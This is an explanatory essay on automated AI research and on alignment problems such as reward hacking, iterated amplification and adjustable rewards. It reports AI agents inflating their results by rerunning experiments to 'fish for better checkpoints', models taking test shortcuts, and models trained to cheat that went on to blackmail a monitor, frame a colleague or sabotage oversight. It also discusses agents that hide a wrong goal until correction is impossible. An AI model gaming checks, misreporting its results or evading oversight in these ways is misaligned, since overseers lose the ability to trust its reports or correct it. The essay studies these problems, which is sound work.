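Machines have made some improvements to AI design. In *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described a system that discovers its own reinforcement learning rule. The rule is a neural network that takes an agent's actions and the resulting rewards as input, and outputs the targets that the agent should learn to predict. Many agents learn different games with the same rule, and an outer process adjusts the rule so that agents using it get more reward.

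The discovered rule outperformed MuZero and other methods designed by people on the standard set of 57 Atari games, and it also worked well on games that were not used to discover it. This comes much closer to Good's process than anything AlphaGo Zero did. However, only part of the design was automated, since people chose the agents' networks, the training games and the outer process. The new rule also did not produce a better successor.

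Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write programs and keeps the ones that perform best in tests. In 2025 it found a faster way to do some of the calculations used in training Gemini, which shortened that training by about 1%. The system therefore sped up the training of the model it relies on, but a 1% saving has almost no effect on how soon the next such improvement arrives.

The research group Epoch AI has tried to test the whole research process, from having an idea to showing that it works. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how the group gave AI agents 3,000 GPU-hours each to find a new way to train language models. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper on this method and had no internet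 access.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, so at equal running time the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than it should. A person can catch this by checking, but a self-improving system that accepted such scores would adopt changes that did nothing. This is one form the evaluation problem could take.

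Newer models probably had the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, while Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped before finishing. So implementing a known idea was also difficult, although it ought to be easier than coming up with a new one.

These results concern a single human method, and many researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to match one good enough to publish. But if AI systems could already replace the people who design them, at least one of these attempts should have come closer.

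### Faster research with people in charge

AI can speed up research long before it can replace researchers, and there is now direct evidence that it does. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.

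The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. It also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says that the public models alone could support a different explanation, with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

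A small experiment offers similar evidence. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's final result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task that was easy to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Research that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

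The companies' own figures mostly measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Suppose writing code took 40% of the time on a project and became eight times faster, while everything else stayed the same. The project would take 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of the original time, or finish about 1.5 times as fast.

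OpenAI's research staff use 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. The median researcher spends over $600 a day on agents, and the heaviest users spend over $7,000. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers because research has many other bottlenecks (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It believes it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

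This is not yet an intelligence explosion. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says, "We are not there yet". However, a doubling of pace is more than many forecasters expected. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

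### What decides whether the acceleration compounds

Whether it compounds depends largely on how quickly research gets harder. Imagine that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling their efficiency lets a company do twice as much research on the same computers. Let *k* be the factor by which the work needed for each doubling exceeds the work for the one before. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take:

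| *k* | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

With *k* = 3, research gets harder faster than the researchers improve, so progress slows even though machines do all the work. With *k* = 2, growth is exponential. With *k* = 1.5, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 48 months. Genewein and colleagues point out that real systems reach a limit long before infinity, so the curve eventually flattens into an S shape.

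Nobody knows *k* for AI research. The best-known comparison is with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that sustaining this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Over 40 years, or 20 doublings, the number of researchers therefore grew by about 15% per doubling. That would make *k* about 1.15, far below 2. But chip-making may be a poor guide to AI research, and chip designers also had increasingly powerful computers and more expensive equipment.

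The calculation also assumes that research depends only on researchers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, because hardware gets 1.5 times better for its price, spending grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. AI can most easily speed up the algorithms, since the other two depend on chip factories and investors. If algorithms improved twice as fast, they would become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three. Total growth would rise from about 11-fold to about 34-fold a year, which means that effective computing power would double only 45% more often.

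Experiments also take time. Suppose that every doubling in the *k* = 1.5 case also needed three months of experiments that nobody could shorten. The doublings would take 15, 12, 9.8 and 8.1 months, and then approach three months without falling below it. Efficiency would still eventually grow 16-fold every year, but the growth would no longer be hyperbolic.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic in the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Better researchers might also need fewer experiments, or learn more from small ones. But AlphaGo Zero had an unusual advantage, because each of its experiments was a game of Go that took about a minute. Training a large language model takes weeks or months, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

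## Can a system that outgrows its teachers be given the right goal?

AlphaGo Zero's designers wanted it to win at Go, and its reward measured exactly that. The program could therefore earn more reward only by doing what its designers wanted, even after it had become far better at Go than any of them.

Even in Go, how well the reward matches the intended goal depends on details. AlphaGo Zero received the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty, so anyone who wanted it to win by large margins would have needed a different reward. The choice of scoring rule also matters, as KataGo's losses from passing too early showed.

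An AI system is aligned if it pursues what people intend. Outside games, developers can rarely measure this directly, so they train on a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, which is the reward developers would be happy to see a system maximise.

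### When the highest reward is the wrong choice

Suppose a developer trains a Spanish tutor on its pupils' exam marks. The tutor can choose among four plans, with invented scores out of 100:

| Plan | Exam mark (the reward) | Spanish the pupil can use a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lessons | 60 | 60 |
| Lessons with daily conversation | 70 | 75 |
| Memorising answers from past exams | 85 | 40 |
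| Getting the exam paper in advance | 100 | 5 |

A weak tutor that can find only the first two plans chooses daily conversation, which is also best for the pupil. A stronger tutor finds the third plan, which gains 15 marks on the exam but loses 35 points of usable Spanish. The strongest tutor chooses the fourth. The exam was a good guide until the tutor could find the last two plans.

Better optimisation isn't always this harmful. In a simple case, each plan's exam mark equals its real value plus a random error, and the errors are as widely spread as the values. Measured in standard deviations of real value, the plan with the best mark out of ten scores about 2.2 above average and is worth 1.1. The best out of a thousand scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3. The gap between mark and real value has doubled, but the pupil is still better off. The tutor in the table does damage because the exam's biggest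 errors all raise the marks of plans that exploit it, and a wider search is more likely to find those plans.

Scorers that learn from human judgements have errors of this kind. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models, networks that score a language model's answers, on pairs of one good answer and one that exploits the scorer. The models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In one category, "hedge stripping", one model did so in only 21% of pairs. Size alone did not help, since the largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

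Even a careful person can't score performance well on some tasks. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the examples of setting economic policy and securing a large computer network. Nobody can understand enough of either problem to judge each decision, and the results may take years to appear.

### Replacing the search with a person

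Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought AlphaGo Zero's training loop suggested a way around this. He published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* the day after DeepMind announced the program. In AlphaGo Zero's loop, a network learns to imitate a stronger search. Christiano proposed keeping the loop but replacing the search with a person who can consult many copies of the model, a method he calls iterated amplification.

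Suppose the question is which risks are greatest in a hundred-page plan for a hospital's computer system. One round would go like this:

1. A person splits the question into ten smaller ones, each about ten pages of the plan, and gives them to ten copies of the model.
2. The copies answer, and the person combines their answers. This takes judgement about values as well as facts, such as whether a leak of patient records is worse than a month's delay.
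3. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the combined answer directly, without the person or the other copies.

In the next round, the person consults ten copies of the improved model. If the first model had learned to imitate one person, and every later imitation were perfect, the next model would match a team of 1 + 10 = 11 people. The one after that would match 1 + 10 × 11 = 111, and the next 1,111. In each round, the person only splits one question and combines ten answers.

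No external reward enters this loop. The goal comes from the person's choices about what to ask and how to weigh the answers, so the method depends on several conditions:

- The first model must already be close enough to what people want.
- The person and the copies, working together, must not end up pursuing something that none of them intends.
- Imitation must not lose the good intentions or add bad ones.
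- Hard questions must break up into parts that the current model can answer.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned nearly as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the researchers wrote a short program to do the splitting, so no human took part. The experiment supports the claim that the loop can be stable without an outside score, but it did not test whether people can split up real problems or whether good intentions survive.

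### The objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out his doubts in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. He says AlphaGo's loop is aligned because it has a "crisp formal loss function", which iterated amplification lacks. In the comments on his own post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. Even a simulated game between two bad players has a winner, which provides a signal that a team of confused assistants doesn't get.

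Yudkowsky's main objection is that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. Thousands of decent clerks could each carry out one step of a calculation without knowing that it was a plan for a robbery. If each assistant works for only a day and sees only a fragment, nobody may understand the whole well enough to object. Christiano replied that bad goals come from particular kinds of optimisation, and that he hoped to combine the assistants without introducing those kinds. He agreed that well-meaning assistants could still carry out a harmful optimisation together. He thought the real disagreement was whether difficult thinking can be split into parts that people understand, and he wanted to settle it by experiment.

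The second dispute is over imitation. Yudkowsky finds the idea of imitating people exciting because a perfect copy of a good person would have that person's goals. But imitating someone perfectly is harder than surpassing their skill. It would be easier to build a program that beat the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. A system able to imitate people that well might already be dangerously capable, and a worse imitation might lose the qualities that made the person safe.

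Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible, and said he wasn't relying on it. He wants the person and the copies to inspect the new model's internal workings as well as its answers, and to look for situations in which it would behave badly. This is also his answer to a problem Yudkowsky calls "X-and-only-X". It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else. Christiano considers developing these inspection methods an unsolved problem, though not a hopeless one.

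They would also have to use little extra computing power. One early idea was to train a million different imitators and compare their predictions, which Yudkowsky estimated would make the system need a million times as much computing power. Christiano agreed that this would be useless, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much, because less careful developers would finish first.

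Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, describes more precisely what the loop needs. A Go program could be highly capable but badly aligned if it searched skilfully for positions that its network had overrated. Mennen argues that in AlphaGo Zero, search corrects such errors while imitation introduces new ones, and training works because the corrections outweigh the new errors. Iterated amplification doesn't need perfect imitation either, as long as the person corrects the errors that imitation introduces.

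Suppose imitation turns 4% of the model's answers bad in every round, and the person's team catches half of the bad answers it inherits. The share of bad answers then rises towards 8%, where the team catches as many bad answers each round as imitation adds. If the team catches none, the share reaches about 40% after ten rounds. Catching half of the errors on average therefore isn't enough if people never notice one kind of error, because that kind keeps building up. The results of finished games protected AlphaGo Zero against this, but a person has no equivalent for questions that nobody can check. Mennen's account rather underplays the protection that AlphaGo Zero had.

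### A reward that the user can adjust

Silver and Sutton want to keep the reward and let people correct it. In the simplest version of their fitness assistant, which learns from measurements of its user, the reward would be

*r* = *w*<sub>1</sub> · heart health + *w*<sub>2</sub> · sleep + *w*<sub>3</sub> · steps

As the assistant changes its advice to increase *r*, a second process changes the weights to increase the user's satisfaction. Suppose *w*<sub>3</sub> is 0.6, the assistant urges a user with a sore knee to keep walking, and the user complains. The second process might then cut *w*<sub>3</sub> to 0.2, and the assistant would start to recommend rest. A few complaints could guide a great deal of learning, because the measurements supply most of the data.

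Silver and Sutton see a reward that can change in response to people as a safety advantage over a fixed one. In the standard example, a system makes paperclips until it has used up the Earth's resources. They argue that signs of human concern could change its reward long before that. They compare this with the way people revise targets when others start to game them, and accept that the approach offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also concede that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

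In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that future AI will probably learn in this way, which is why the plan worries him. A step counter can record steps that nobody walked, and a drugged user sleeps longer. Changing the weight given to each measurement doesn't help if every measurement can go up without the user getting fitter. With a hundred measurements instead of three, Byrnes writes, the designer has only a "100-dimensional snake pit" to choose from. The user's satisfaction is also a measurement, and a capable agent might raise it through pressure or deception.

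Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today. Developers train an agent, see it misbehave, change the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once agents plan well enough to treat being switched off or retrained as an obstacle. An agent with the wrong goal would then have a reason to look well-behaved until nobody could correct it.

The agent's own predictions of reward can also cause trouble. It chooses plans using a learned estimate of their value, which can be wrong in situations unlike its training. The actual reward normally corrects the estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to alter the reward itself. Byrnes illustrates how the estimate and the actual reward can differ with a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would be highly rewarding, but the person avoids it because they predict its value to be low.

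Rewarding an agent only for short-term results would remove much of its incentive for elaborate schemes. Byrnes notes that other DeepMind researchers are studying such a method, called MONA. He says they see long-term strategies that people can't understand as a danger, while Silver and Sutton welcome such strategies. He thinks the method would also make the agents much less useful.

In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that an agent could change its goals in response to human distress, but adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers, which concedes much of Byrnes's point. A reader of Byrnes's post argued that companies will have to solve reward hacking anyway, because an agent that writes impressive papers with false results is no use to them. Byrnes replied that a company could withhold the reward until it had checked that the work made money. The agent would then be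 very useful but still care only about the reward, and the arrangement would last until the agent could seize the reward for itself.

Byrnes is right that adjusting a reward doesn't remove the incentive to exploit it. His claim that every setting of the weights is dangerous depends on the agent being powerful enough to force or deceive its user. No experiment has tested Silver and Sutton's scheme with such an agent. With weaker systems, safety depends on whether people notice the fault in time.

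OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model try to please people by endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI noticed the problem and began to withdraw the update on 28 April 2025, three days after releasing it. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal.

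Silver and Sutton could point out that people complained and the company fixed the problem within days. But the complaints that led to the fix came from outside the training process, and the ratings used in training had helped cause the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better proxy but takes longer to measure.

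### How often models exploit their rewards

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as cleaning data and making programs faster. Each task had an honest solution, but a model could also take shortcuts that would satisfy the checker without doing the work. The models were not told that anyone was looking for shortcuts.

The most useful comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same design and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by RL from automatic checks, did so in 13.9%. Given the sample sizes, the true rates could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and from 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. RL may not be the only cause, however, because the models' later training also differed in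 other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison "suggestive" and warns against generalising from one family of models.

RL doesn't have to produce this behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included RL, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. On harder versions, their shortcut rates were 1.8% and 1.2%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%. No model's rate fell. Since the shortcuts were the same in both versions, Thaman attributes the increase to shortcuts becoming more attractive as honest work became harder. That is a bad sign for systems meant to work on problems beyond human ability.

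When Thaman protected the scoring system and restricted access to files, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models completed almost the same number of tasks. These changes blocked shortcuts that someone had already recognised, and Thaman expects more capable models to find subtler ones.

### Does the habit spread?

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied whether a model that learns to exploit tests also behaves worse elsewhere. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which an honest solution would fail. The prompt mentioned ways to pass anyway. They then scored the model from 0 to 1 on ten measures of bad conduct. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague.

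By the end of training, the models that had learned to exploit the tests did so nearly every time. Their average scores for bad conduct had clearly risen, to between 0.25 and 0.36, although training had not rewarded blackmail or framing anyone. Models that never learned to exploit the tests showed no such rise.

Changing the wording of the training prompt prevented most of the spread. When the prompt said that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case, the model still exploited them, but it scored about as well on the other measures as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny infer that pretraining had linked cheating with wider wrongdoing, so a model that learns to cheat also picks up other behaviour that goes with cheating in human writing, unless the prompt presents the cheating as acceptable.

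They also tried to break the link in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described exploiting tests as helpful. The model then described the practice favorably, even when challenged. But after the same RL it behaved worse than before, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. A developer who had only asked the model for its opinions would have expected it to behave better.

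These results come from one model and one set of problems, and other groups have found weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, ran similar experiments on four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the models that learned to exploit tests had overall rates of bad conduct between about 2% and 15%. One framed the colleague 71% of the time, but another behaved better after training. Jose and Stastny report that the change of wording had no measurable benefit in those experiments.

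*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports mixed results. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned reward hacking sabotaged oversight more often than a comparison model. GPT-4o, after training on examples of reward hacking, showed no misconduct on the main test. So learning to reward hack can lead to other bad behavior, but nobody can yet predict reliably when it will.

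### Would a self-taught system share our concepts?

In these experiments, researchers could often read what the model was doing. Among Thaman's models that showed their reasoning, the model wrote a justification in 72% of reward hacking cases, usually that the shortcut was efficient. Jose and Stastny could use a sentence of English to change what a model learned. Reading a model's reasoning and guiding its learning in English both depend on concepts that the model picked up from human text. Silver and Sutton themselves warn that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret.

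Training on human text makes a system's reasoning easier to read, but that reasoning is not always honest. In the other 28% of Thaman's cases, the model gave no justification. Golechha and colleagues found that when they penalised one model for straying from its original behaviour, it more often exploited the tests while writing as if it were solving the problem properly.

Learning without human text might remove one danger. If the link between cheating and blackmail comes from human writing, a system that had never seen any would have no basis for connecting the two. It could still exploit its reward, as the Spanish tutor does, and it would also lack the good habits in human writing. Byrnes thinks the good habits matter more than the bad ones. He argues that today's language models are mostly decent because pretraining makes them imitate people, and that agents trained mainly by RL would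 be indifferent to human welfare unless someone designed a reward that made them care. His argument is based on how the algorithms work, and it remains untested because nobody has built a broadly capable agent without human text.

A self-taught system can share some concepts with people. AlphaGo Zero found many of the ideas that human players use, because those ideas help anyone who plays Go. Chess champions could also partly learn AlphaZero's stranger chess ideas. A system that studied the physical world might likewise arrive at concepts such as weight and temperature. We have less reason to expect it to arrive at fairness or consent, because those concepts depend on what people need from one another.

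It could learn those words later by talking to people, and Silver and Sutton's agents would have to do so to understand their users. Byrnes replies that understanding a norm is different from following it. An agent that watches people queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream and what happens to those who push in, but this gives it no reason to wait its turn if it could push in without consequences.
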